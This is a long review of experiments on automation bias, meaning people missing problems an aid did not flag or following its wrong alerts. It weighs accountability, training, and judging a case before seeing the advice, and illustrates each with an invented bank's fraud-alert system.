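At the invented bank, what an audit covers matters as much as whether there is one. The experiments give some reason to predict fewer commission errors if analysts expect to explain whether their decisions about individual payments were right, but none if they expect their manager to ask how many alerts they cleared per hour. Even in the first case, omission errors would not fall for payments the aid never flagged, because the analysts do not see them.

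Part of the difference between the groups may come from unusually poor performance in the comparison group. Besides facing no interview, its members believed that nobody was recording what they did, so they had less reason to try and perhaps less reason to take the task seriously at all. Workers are almost never in that position. A bank's system records every decision, whether or not anyone asks about it, and an analyst who isn't audited is still trying to do her job. A bank that introduced audits would therefore not gain the part of the improvement that came from the comparison group's poor performance.

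Results from the speed and tracking groups partly address this objection. These groups also expected to justify what they did, but they did not improve, so expecting to be questioned was not enough to make people careful. The benefit must have depended on what people expected to justify.

Telling people that they must justify their accuracy also tells them that accuracy is the goal. Perhaps the experimenters could have achieved the same result by saying "accuracy matters more than speed" without asking for a justification. Separating the two explanations would require another group with the same goal and the same recording of its performance, but nobody to answer to. Tetlock found that stressing the importance of a prediction task made people more overconfident, while accountability made them less so. This is a reason to think that expecting to be questioned has its own effect, although the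 task involved no automated aid.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, notes that the researcher in the earlier experiments posed as an authority figure and stayed close by. People tend to comply with an authority in the room, but most workplaces cannot keep one there all day. Wilkins also points out that most accountability experiments are short, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. In the simulator it had to last for about an hour. An analyst might be careful for an hour after her manager's announcement on Monday and return to her old habits by Wednesday.

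### Two smaller experiments

Later tests of accountability with automated systems are few and small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) asked 52 undergraduates to identify targets in a simulated combat task, where a mistake could mean firing on their own side or failing to recognise an enemy. They had an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Only some of the students were held accountable.

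Students with the worse aid made more identification errors than those with the better aid, but only when they were not accountable. The simplest explanation is that accountable students noticed when the poor aid was wrong and stopped following it.

The result is weaker than it sounds. If Shah and Bliss divided the students evenly among the four combinations of aid and accountability, each group had only 13, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. A gap between the two aids may also close because accountable students do better with the poor aid or because they do worse with the good one, and only the first would be a benefit. The experiment modestly supports the student results from the flight simulator and adds a setting in which the aid is wrong much more often.

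Wilkins's study at Arizona State University shows more clearly how accountability can change what people try to do. Forty people played a game in which each managed a hospital next to one run by a computer agent. Each patient needed a room, a nurse, and either a doctor or a surgeon. The player and the agent each scored a point for every patient treated in their own hospital. Players could also give staff to the agent, which gave staff to them about as often. When one hospital was busy the other was quiet, so sharing could help both.

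Half of the players read in their training slides that an expert would interview them afterwards and ask them to justify their strategies. The other half heard that a broken hard drive prevented the researchers from collecting any data, and an unplugged drive lay next to the computer to make this believable. Both groups then played for 16 minutes. Their average results were:

| | Expected an interview | Believed nobody was collecting data |
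|---|---|---|
| Staff given to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Player's own score | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Agent's score | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Combined score | 137.55 | 135.8 |

The players who expected an interview gave away about 50% more staff than the other players. Their own scores fell and the agent's rose, but the small difference in the combined score could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that accountability helped the two hospitals treat more patients overall. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), the published version of the study, also reports that the players who expected an interview took longer to make their decisions.

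Wilkins interprets the sharing as a sign that accountable players were more engaged with the system as a whole. They may have been, but they did not report more mental demand or effort than the other players. A simpler explanation is that sharing is easy to defend. A player who expects an expert to ask about her strategy can say that she helped the other hospital, which sounds better than saying she kept her nurses to herself. People in Tetlock's experiments moved towards the opinions of an audience they knew, and these players may have moved towards what they imagined the expert would approve of.

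The agent in this game gave no recommendations, so the study cannot show whether accountability reduces automation bias. It is relevant to the comparison group in the 2000 experiment, because Wilkins also told the comparison group that there would be no record of what they did. The two groups ended up pursuing somewhat different goals, and the unrecorded players scored more points for their own hospitals than the accountable players did. This weakens the argument that people simply stop trying when they think nobody is recording them, and supports the view that such experiments compare people who want different things.

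Wilkins also tried to measure accountability by asking the players how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Those who expected an interview gave slightly lower answers than those who did not (5.55 against 5.95 out of 7), a difference well within what chance could produce. The question may have been a poor measure, since people who take an upcoming interview with an expert seriously may feel less prepared for it. Still, the two groups behaved differently without a reliable difference in their answers, which is a reason not to rely on people's reports of how accountable they feel.

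Wilkins calls it an open question whether accountability can direct people's effort towards a particular part of a complex system. The 2000 experiment had already partly answered it, since only accountability for overall performance or accuracy reduced the errors. A drone operator cannot attend to navigation, reconnaissance and flight control with equal care, and the experiment suggests that holding her accountable for one may leave the aid's mistakes in another unnoticed.

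### Airline pilots

In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots, who had work habits to fall back on, unlike students who had just learned a simulator. The pilots flew aircraft with "glass cockpits", in which computer displays have replaced most of the dials. In the experiment, they flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Some failures tested whether pilots would miss something the automation had not announced, and others tested whether they would follow the automation when it was wrong. The experimenters told some of the pilots they were accountable and gave the others no such instruction.

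The instruction had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. For an employer, this is the most important result, because a manager who announces an audit is doing what the experimenters did.

Some pilots reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation, whether or not anyone had told them they were accountable. These pilots were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other information, and they made fewer errors.

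The finding does not show that accountability works as long as people feel accountable, because nobody assigned that feeling. When experimenters randomly assign an instruction, the groups should be alike in other ways, so a later difference between them probably comes from the instruction. Pilots who feel accountable may differ from their colleagues in many other ways. For instance, conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might change nothing.

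Pilots' behaviour could also have influenced how accountable they said they felt. If a pilot described her attitude after a flight in which she had cross-checked every message and caught a failure, she would naturally say that she felt responsible for supervising the automation. The measure also overlaps with the behaviour, because a pilot who feels accountable for her "strategies of interaction with the automation" probably has a strategy, and the most obvious one is to check the automation. Finally, Mosier and her co-authors made this comparison after the main test had found nothing, and searching the data for other patterns makes chance findings more likely.

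Two earlier reports can make the case for accountability among pilots look stronger than it is. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) studied two groups of people in a simulated cockpit. Their summary, like that of the 1996 paper by Mosier and colleagues, concerns participants who *perceived* themselves as accountable. Neither summary gives the effect of assigning accountability, although the title of the Burdick paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, suggests a remedy. The same researchers wrote these papers within about two years, partly on what seem to be the same experiments, so it would be a mistake to count them as separate confirmations.

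One possible reason the instruction helped students and not pilots is that the pilots already felt accountable. A serious error in their profession leads to an investigation, and a few words from an experimenter add little to that. On this view, accountability does reduce errors, and the comparison groups explain much of the difference between the studies, because the instruction could make unrecorded students feel much more accountable but could add almost nothing for working pilots.

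That explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case for introducing audits at a bank. Fraud analysts also have managers, performance reviews and records of their decisions. If professionals are already as accountable as an announcement can make them, the student result overstates what an announcement would do for them. The explanation also implies that ordinary professional accountability leaves much automation bias in place, since pilots still made errors.

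The study may also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. Working pilots are hard to recruit, and a statistically non-significant result does not show that there was no effect. Pilots may also need different help than students do. In further experiments with the student simulator, neither a second crew member nor an on-screen reminder to verify reduced errors, but explicit training about the two types of error did reduce commission errors.

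In one event, the automation warned pilots of an engine fire, but the warning was false and the other cockpit indications did not support it. Shutting down the engine because of the warning alone would have been a serious commission error, since the pilot would have lost a healthy engine.

When the pilots later described how they had made their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues that had never appeared but that they would have expected to see if the automation had been right. A pilot who had acted on a false fire warning might sincerely recall another sign of fire that the simulator had never shown, and so believe that she had checked the warning and found it to be true.

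This complicates process accountability, which depends on people being able to explain how they reached a decision. Suppose the bank's auditor asks an analyst why she blocked the customer who pays the same landlord every month. She might say, and believe, that the receiving account was new, because receiving accounts in frauds usually are. Her answer would sound sensible to the auditor even if she had never checked the account's age, or had checked and not found it to be new. Unless he compares her answer with what was on the screen at the time, he will credit her with verifying an alert that she only followed.

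## Why reviewers miss unflagged problems and follow wrong alerts

Both errors involve too little independent checking, but they start differently. A reviewer makes an omission error when the aid raises no alert, so nothing prompts her to look. She makes a commission error after an alert has drawn her attention to the case. She may not check the alert, she may check it but give too little weight to what she finds, or she may look at the right evidence without taking it in. Getting her to open more records will prevent few errors if she already opens them all but doesn't absorb what they contain.

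### Checking less while the aid is silent

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology recorded how often people looked at the raw evidence while supervising a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system occasionally developed a fault, such as a leaking valve, and an automated aid raised the alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could also check tank levels and gas flows, but they had to click on each reading to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds, so the click log showed every reading they had opened.

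Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used this simulation with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, half the students saw it miss two of ten faults, while the others saw it catch all ten. In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth.

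In the quiet two minutes before each of the first nine faults, students who had seen the aid miss faults in training opened about 19 readings a minute, and the others opened about 14. When the aid missed the tenth fault, 18% of the students who had seen misses and 80% of the others failed to notice before the cabin reached a critical state.

The evidence that less clicking caused the omissions is incomplete. The difference in clicking was small compared with the difference in errors, and the students who caught the tenth fault had not clicked significantly more than those who missed it. With only 23 students, though, the comparison could easily have failed to detect a real difference. Expecting a miss may have changed how attentively students read the gauges as well as how often they opened them.

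When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the two groups had almost the same error rate, at 18% and 22%, so a single miss seems to have taught the unprepared students to watch the system. A bank cannot count on its analysts learning this way, because an analyst who never opened a payment will usually not find out that it was fraudulent.

Some drop in checking is also sensible. At the invented bank, 1% of all payments are fraudulent, but only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged payments are (about 0.1%). Suppose that a check costs $5 of an analyst's time and always detects fraud if there is any, and that a typical fraud costs the bank $1,000. With no aid, checking a random payment saves $10 on average (1% of $1,000), which is more than the check costs. Checking a payment that the aid did not flag saves only about $1.06 on average, so the bank loses nearly $4 per check. If a fraud costs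 the bank the full amount of the payment, only unflagged payments above about $4,700 are worth checking.

This reasoning is less of an excuse for the students in Skitka's flight simulator, who could check a gauge at a glance, although people tend to overlook rare problems even without an aid. The bank's calculation also depends on knowing how many frauds the aid misses. If fraudsters change their methods and nobody looks at unflagged payments, the bank may keep using the old figure long after it stops being accurate.

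### Three routes to a commission error

At the end of the session, Bahner and her co-authors had the aid name the wrong fault, and 17 of the 23 students (74%) ordered the repair it recommended. These students had already been checking the aid's diagnoses less thoroughly when they were correct, opening 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% among the students who later caught the mistake.

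About 80% of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not completed the check. The rest had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. They might have noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, or missed it, and it is impossible to tell which from a log of clicks.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tried to separate the two explanations. In their first experiment, 42 students used an aid and 14 worked without one. The experimenters told the students with an aid to check its diagnoses. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so the commission effect was about 36 percentage points.

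Eleven of the 18 students had opened every necessary reading, so most of these errors did not come from a failure to check. Students who caught the mistake looked at each reading for longer than they had when the aid was right, as people do when something doesn't fit. Those who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students kept checking out of routine but no longer paid attention to it. They compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something they are looking straight at.

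To test this, they ran a second experiment with 88 students and froze the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked what the student had looked at and what the readings had been. Of the eleven students who had accepted the diagnosis, six had not completed the check. Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these four remembered the normal nitrogen flow that the wrong diagnosis implied, when the actual flow had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

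| Experiment | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | Had not completed the check | Had completed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 | about 80% | about 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first | 18 of 42 | 7 (39%) | 11 (61%), probably inattentive |
| Manzey and colleagues, second | 11 of 88 | 6 (55%) | 4 (36%) inattentive, 1 (9%) discounted the evidence |

Incomplete checking thus accounted for between two fifths and four fifths of the errors. The numbers are small, and the researchers may have counted differently. In the 2012 experiments, a check counted as complete if it covered the strictly necessary readings, whereas in the earlier study checking was scored against all the relevant ones. Under a broader standard, more people would count as not having checked.

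The questionnaire also came after the students had made their decision. A student who noticed the low nitrogen flow and dismissed it might have remembered it as normal a minute later, much as the airline pilots "remembered" signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. So some of the four students counted as inattentive may have noticed the evidence and discounted it. The viewing times in the first experiment make this less likely, since someone who sees a contradiction and decides to ignore it would probably pause over it. Manzey and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in a simulator, in which pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display and were still mistaken about which mode it was in.

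People leave checks unfinished partly because checking takes effort. In the first 2012 experiment, students opened nearly 98% of the necessary readings when a check needed only two. For the most complex faults, which they could confirm only by intervening in the system and watching the result, they completed about 91% of the steps. Over time they also stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which saved effort and left the check just as conclusive.

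Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute complacency to competition for attention from other tasks. The Berlin students had two side tasks, and many analysts have a queue of alerts. But a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found that automation bias also occurred when people had only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan.

### Putting the contrary evidence in plain view

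In the flight simulator, students often followed wrong directives from the automated aid although they knew the gauges were always right. Either they did not look at the gauges, or they looked and believed the aid anyway. Skitka tried to find out which by removing the need to look. She described emergencies in which a computer and the gauges disagreed, told students how reliable each was, and asked what they would do.

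In one scenario, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show that the other is failing. Seventy students each made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. The computer and the gauges were each right 50%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the nearest airport was either close or far away. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to 1 (always follow the computer), the students averaged 0.01. They mostly followed the more reliable source and had no significant preference when the two were equally reliable.

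An average could be near zero even if some people always favour the computer and others always favour the gauges. The scores did cluster around −0.33 and 0.33, and Skitka concludes that some students systematically preferred one source. But the two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices, and a student who chose the computer in those six and the more reliable source in the other 12 would score exactly 0.33. The clusters could therefore reflect how students broke ties, without any of them ignoring better evidence.

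Skitka adapted the scenario from an earlier flight simulation. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues found that 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist told them to, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist (recounted in Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*). The contrast with Skitka's students suggests that people follow wrong advice largely because they don't find or notice the evidence against it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the pilots had an emergency to deal with and were not given a percentage for each instrument.

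Skitka also suspected that people prefer acting to doing nothing. In two more scenarios, one source indicated a need for action while the other indicated that all was well. A driver had to decide whether to stop a car that might be overheating, and a supervisor whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. Students again had no overall preference for the computer, but they leaned towards whichever source indicated a need for action. In the reactor scenario, where positive scores favoured the computer, they averaged 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one.

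This preference was stronger when wrongly keeping the reactor running could release radiation. In the car scenario, it appeared only when the driver was in a safe neighbourhood. Skitka calls it a bias because people sometimes acted on the less reliable source. That seems too harsh, since shutting down a healthy reactor does less harm than running an overheating one. It can be right to act on a fairly weak warning when wrongly ignoring it would be much worse.

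The result matters for alerts because they nearly always call for action, while the evidence against them usually suggests that nothing is wrong. An analyst who blocks the monthly rent payment may know that the payment history is better evidence than the alert but think that a late rent payment does less damage than a fraud.

### Following AI advice against one's own judgement

Jovchevski and his co-authors divide automation bias into two types. *Weak* automation bias means following an aid without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. *Strong* automation bias means following it even after attending to such evidence. They regard the weak type as negligence and the strong type as unwarranted deference to a machine. The students who tried to verify the diagnosis but never registered the evidence against it fit neither type well.

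Only one of the 11 students who erred in the second Berlin experiment clearly showed the strong type. It may be more common with AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the study of tumour-cell estimates, experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's in 67 of 560 cases. Their accuracy improved in 29 of these cases and worsened in the other 38, which were the cases of automation bias. Time pressure did not make such changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

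Jovchevski and colleagues argue that overtrust depends on how good the system actually is, not on the user's confidence. They are responding to the objection that an expert who is unsure of her own estimate may be right to defer to a system that has served her well. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income will repay, but the AI rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the AI's data contain too few people with such incomes, yet he defers to it because it has usually been right.

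The loan officer does seem biased, because he had a specific reason to distrust the AI in this case, but the tumour-cell experts may have had no such reason. Even a very good adviser will sometimes lead a person to abandon a correct answer, so the experts' 38 bad changes were not necessarily all unreasonable. To judge whether the experts deferred too much, we would need to know what they could have known about the AI's accuracy at the time.

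A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues provides better evidence of discounting. Participants in a trust game saw another player's past choices and judged whether that player would cooperate with them. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated themselves, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

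These participants had the contrary evidence in front of them and had drawn the right conclusion from it, so a failure to search cannot explain their choice. Skitka's students had an exact accuracy figure for each source. People who see only a label identifying advice as coming from an AI have to guess how good it is, and they may guess too high. Explaining why the aid makes mistakes may not correct this. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people trusted an automated aid more after learning why it might err, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

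### Which routes accountability can repair

Expecting to justify their accuracy plausibly makes people check more, as it seems to have done in the flight simulator. The Berlin experiments give a rough upper limit on how many commission errors more checking could prevent. If accountability had made every student complete the check, and a complete check had always worked, it would have prevented about 80% of the errors in the study by Bahner and colleagues, and 7 of 18 and 6 of 11 in the two later experiments. The real benefit would be smaller, because some students who completed the check would still not have taken in what they saw. But these students were already opening more than 90% of the necessary readings, and a workplace where people rarely check has more room for improvement.

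There is less reason to expect accountability to stop reviewers from looking at information without paying attention to it. Tetlock's participants remembered the evidence in a criminal case better if they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict, which suggests that they read it more attentively. But they read only one, unfamiliar case, whereas a fraud analyst opens the same kind of payment history dozens of times a day and nearly always finds nothing surprising in it.

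An audit could even encourage reviewers to open records without reading them. Suppose the bank's auditor checks the click log to see whether the analyst opened the customer's payment history. She can satisfy him by opening it for two seconds on every case. If he instead asks her what the history contained, she has to have read it, and he can compare her answer with the record.

Misplaced trust may be even harder to correct. An analyst who believes the aid is better than she is can sincerely defend following it, and following it may also be safer for her career. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about software that predicts reoffending. Many did not consider the software particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced their personal and professional risk. People in that position discount their own judgement because they expect to answer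 for the decision, so reminding them that they are accountable could make the problem worse.

### Orders, prompts, partners and training

Skitka also compared several other remedies in the flight simulator. She recruited 144 students, of whom 48 flew alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to monitor the screen and worked through 75 multiplication problems. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive from the aid. The crews also received one of three kinds of training:

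| What the training told the crews | Wrong directives followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could verify directives | 3.84 |
| They must verify directives | 3.31 |
| People tend to make omission and commission errors, and they must verify directives | 2.59 |

Neither the co-pilot nor the prompt had a significant effect on either type of error. None of the training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Ordering crews to verify did not by itself significantly reduce commission errors, but crews who also learned about the two types of error followed fewer wrong directives.

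Skitka reports that these crews did better than both other groups, but her averages and standard deviations clearly support only the comparison with crews who were told they could verify. The difference from crews who were only ordered to verify (3.31 versus 2.59) is about one and a half standard errors with 32 crews in each group, so chance could easily produce it. Teaching combined with an order therefore seems to work better than permission to verify, but how much the teaching adds to the order is uncertain. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from the order alone.

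The prompt probably failed because it accompanied every directive, right or wrong, so it didn't help students pick out the wrong ones. It could not have prevented omission errors, since it appeared only when the aid issued a message. Adding a co-pilot may not have helped because people often try less hard when they share a task. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone.

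Seeing an aid fail has had larger effects than being told that it can. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, all the students knew that the aid could be wrong, but only half had seen it give a wrong diagnosis early in the session. When it later gave all of them a wrong diagnosis, 2 of the 44 students who had seen it fail accepted the diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The number of correct diagnoses the aid had given immediately beforehand, 5 or 20, made no significant difference. Students who had seen the early failure slowly regained some trust in the aid, but they still opened about 97% of the necessary readings and did not take significantly longer to decide.

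*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), a smaller experiment with 24 participants, likewise found that failures during training reduced complacency but did not remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic, stating that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The results are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some people in every trained group still made errors.

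People also seem to learn lessons specific to the kind of failure they have seen. Bahner and colleagues found that students who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm, but were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses. In earlier research by the same laboratory, people who had seen false diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system any more closely between alarms.

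Skitka concludes from her scenarios that both errors come from the same lack of vigilance. The Berlin results suggest that people can check an aid's alerts carefully without watching for problems it missed, or the other way round. At the invented bank, an analyst who has seen many false alerts may become very good at questioning them but still assume that an unflagged payment is legitimate.

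## Judging a case before seeing the alert

Audits, orders and training all leave the alert as the first thing an analyst learns about a payment. Judgement before the alert changes that order. At the invented bank, it would work like this:

1. The analyst opens the payment and its records, while the software hides the alert, the risk score and the aid's reasons.
2. She records a decision and her main reason for it, such as "honest, because the customer has paid this landlord every month for two years".
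3. The software shows her the aid's output.
4. She confirms or revises her decision, and the software keeps both answers.

Because the bank has both answers on file, it can count how often analysts abandon a correct first answer, which it cannot learn from final decisions alone. The evidence on whether the procedure reduces commission errors is mixed. The 2021 experiment that made the idea popular found fewer of them, but two experiments from 2026 found more.

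### Why the order might matter

People's judgements tend to stay close to the first figure or opinion they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*. An analyst who starts from "probably fraud" may look mainly for signs of fraud and read ambiguous records as suspicious. In the Berlin life-support experiments, three students opened the right reading but misremembered it as normal, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied. Writing the value down before seeing the diagnosis would have made that mistake less likely.

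An independent first judgement also keeps the analyst from counting the alert twice. Among the bank's alerts there are 90 frauds and 495 honest payments, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 5.5, a probability of about 15%. Suppose that a long, regular payment history is ten times as common among the honest payments as among the frauds. The odds then fall to 1 to 55, a probability of just under 2%. But the analyst will reach this figure only if she judges the history independently of the alert. If the alert has already made the history look suspicious to her, she may treat it as neutral and stay at 15%.

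Hiding the alert until the analyst records a first judgement protects that judgement from the alert's influence, even if she has no particular wish to resist it. Expecting an audit, by contrast, only gives her a reason to resist. Hiding the alert cannot make her read the case carefully, because she can type "looks fine" after two seconds, and she can still defer to the alert in her final decision. It should therefore reduce skipped or inattentive checks more than misplaced trust in the alert.

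### Delays, requests and partial output

Some designs require less of the reviewer. The software can delay the aid's output to give her time to form a view, or show it only if she requests it. Neither design makes her commit to an answer first, so she can wait without forming a view or request the output immediately. A third design requires an answer but shows her the aid's output only if it conflicts with hers.

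Software can also withhold part of the output, such as the verdict, and show the reviewer the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, originally planned to ask people to judge whether claims were true, with both an AI's verdict and the underlying documents available. In the first three trial sessions, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, so they asked people to decide whether to use its prediction instead. In the main experiment, the 208 participants still named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. Easy access to good evidence may therefore have some of the same effect as requiring reviewers to give their own answer first.

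Revealing an explanation piece by piece has less support. Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, had people judge short news items before and after seeing an AI's verdict. When the AI was wrong, about 61% of final answers agreed with it, whether it gave only a verdict or also highlighted the words that had influenced it. People who saw the highlighted words one step at a time moved towards wrong verdicts less often, but the statistical evidence for a difference was weak.

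The wording of a prompt can matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, participants overlooked more of the AI's errors with a "what if" prompt than with one about assumptions. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explores a bigger change, in which the AI builds on the user's own reasons instead of starting with a recommendation.

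### The 2021 experiment

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people seldom examine an AI's explanations and instead form a general impression of whether to follow it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), a later online study, found that participants often spent little time on the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to make people think first.

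Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in 75% of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. A further group had no AI. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove:

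| | No AI | AI shown at once | Three forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The third row is calculated roughly from the other figures, given that the AI was right on three questions out of four. Wrong suggestions lowered participants' accuracy by 41 percentage points when shown immediately, and the forcing designs recovered 19 points. When the AI was right, the same designs seem to have lowered accuracy by about five points. Right suggestions were three times as common, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out.

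At these rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy if the aid were wrong more than about one time in five. The bank's alerts are well past that threshold, at about 85% wrong. But forcing would probably prevent fewer commission errors at the bank than it did in the study, because analysts who see mostly false alerts probably don't follow them as readily as these participants followed an AI that was usually right.

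The experiment also provides little evidence about the specific effect of answering first. Buçinca and her co-authors combined the three forcing designs in their main analysis and found no significant differences among them.

### Later tests with mixed results

A direct comparison by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, had the opposite result. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a student support office and to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. An AI also made a prediction for each student and was right about 11 of the 15. Half of the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the others gave their own answer before seeing it. Some participants in each half also saw an explanation.

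Answering before seeing the AI's prediction raised the odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction by a factor of about 1.6, with or without explanations. Participants who answered first changed their answer in 35% of the cases where the AI's prediction differed from it. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, the same as the AI's. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to the AI's prediction.

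However, all the participants saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result may depend on those four students. The researchers also counted every agreement with a wrong prediction as overreliance, even if the participant had made the same mistake alone. Such shared mistakes mattered in another experiment.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of photographs and asked whether both were of the same person. The AI's answer was correct for 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 86 participants judged 40 pairs without advice and 40 with the AI's answer beside the faces. For another 40 pairs, they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their answers.

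| Wrong final answers | AI's answer beside the faces | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| When the AI was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Overall | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The overall difference was not significant, but answering first shifted the errors towards the cases where the AI was wrong. Before seeing any advice, participants were wrong about 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong. Against that baseline, the commission effect was about 3 percentage points when participants saw the AI's answer with the faces and 12 when they answered first.

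Participants had already made about two thirds of the errors in the 38% on their own. The AI agreed with them, so no advice appeared and they had no reason to look again. Kokje and colleagues note that answering first does better if these cases are left out. That comparison is unfair because it removes people who made the mistake unaided from one condition and keeps them in the other. Still, the AI was wrong about only nine of the 120 pairs, and other pairs might give a different result.

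Letting people request advice did not improve accuracy either. The 80 participants in one experiment asked for the AI's answer on about 27% of the pairs. They did better on pairs where they had not asked if the AI was wrong, but worse if it was right. They followed the advice more readily when they had asked for it, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

In a third experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested it for about 13% of the pairs, and on those pairs they were less likely to follow the AI, even when it was right.

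Whether reviewers benefit from reconsidering a case after seeing the alert depends on how well they can tell good advice from bad. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned 94 of 203 initially correct answers (46%). This was close to the rate at which they corrected initially wrong answers when the AI was right (200 of 481, or 42%).

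Participants in the face-matching experiment were much more selective, abandoning 16% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them but correcting 59% of their wrong ones. Perhaps this is because someone who doubts a match can look at the photographs again, while someone who knows little about diet has nothing to check the AI against. A fraud analyst can similarly check an alert against a good payment history, but has less to check it against when the customer is new.

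Most research on AI advice does not vary whether people judge a case before or after seeing the advice, so it cannot settle whether the order matters. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow advice when they should, 20 of which used novices. In 20 studies, people answered before seeing the advice, which makes changes of mind easy to measure, and only four studies showed the advice from the start.

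### Radiologists

Radiologists in a study by Dratsch and colleagues were much less accurate when the advice shown with the images was wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with category suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build the readers' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category for about 80% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The study had no unaided readings for comparison, so some of the gap may be because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder.

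Experience seems to have protected readers more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 with or without it. If that is typical, hiding the AI's marks at first would help inexperienced readers most.

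Spillner and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which veterinary radiologists who gave their own reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it. Less agreement is an improvement only if the drop occurs mostly in cases where the AI is wrong.

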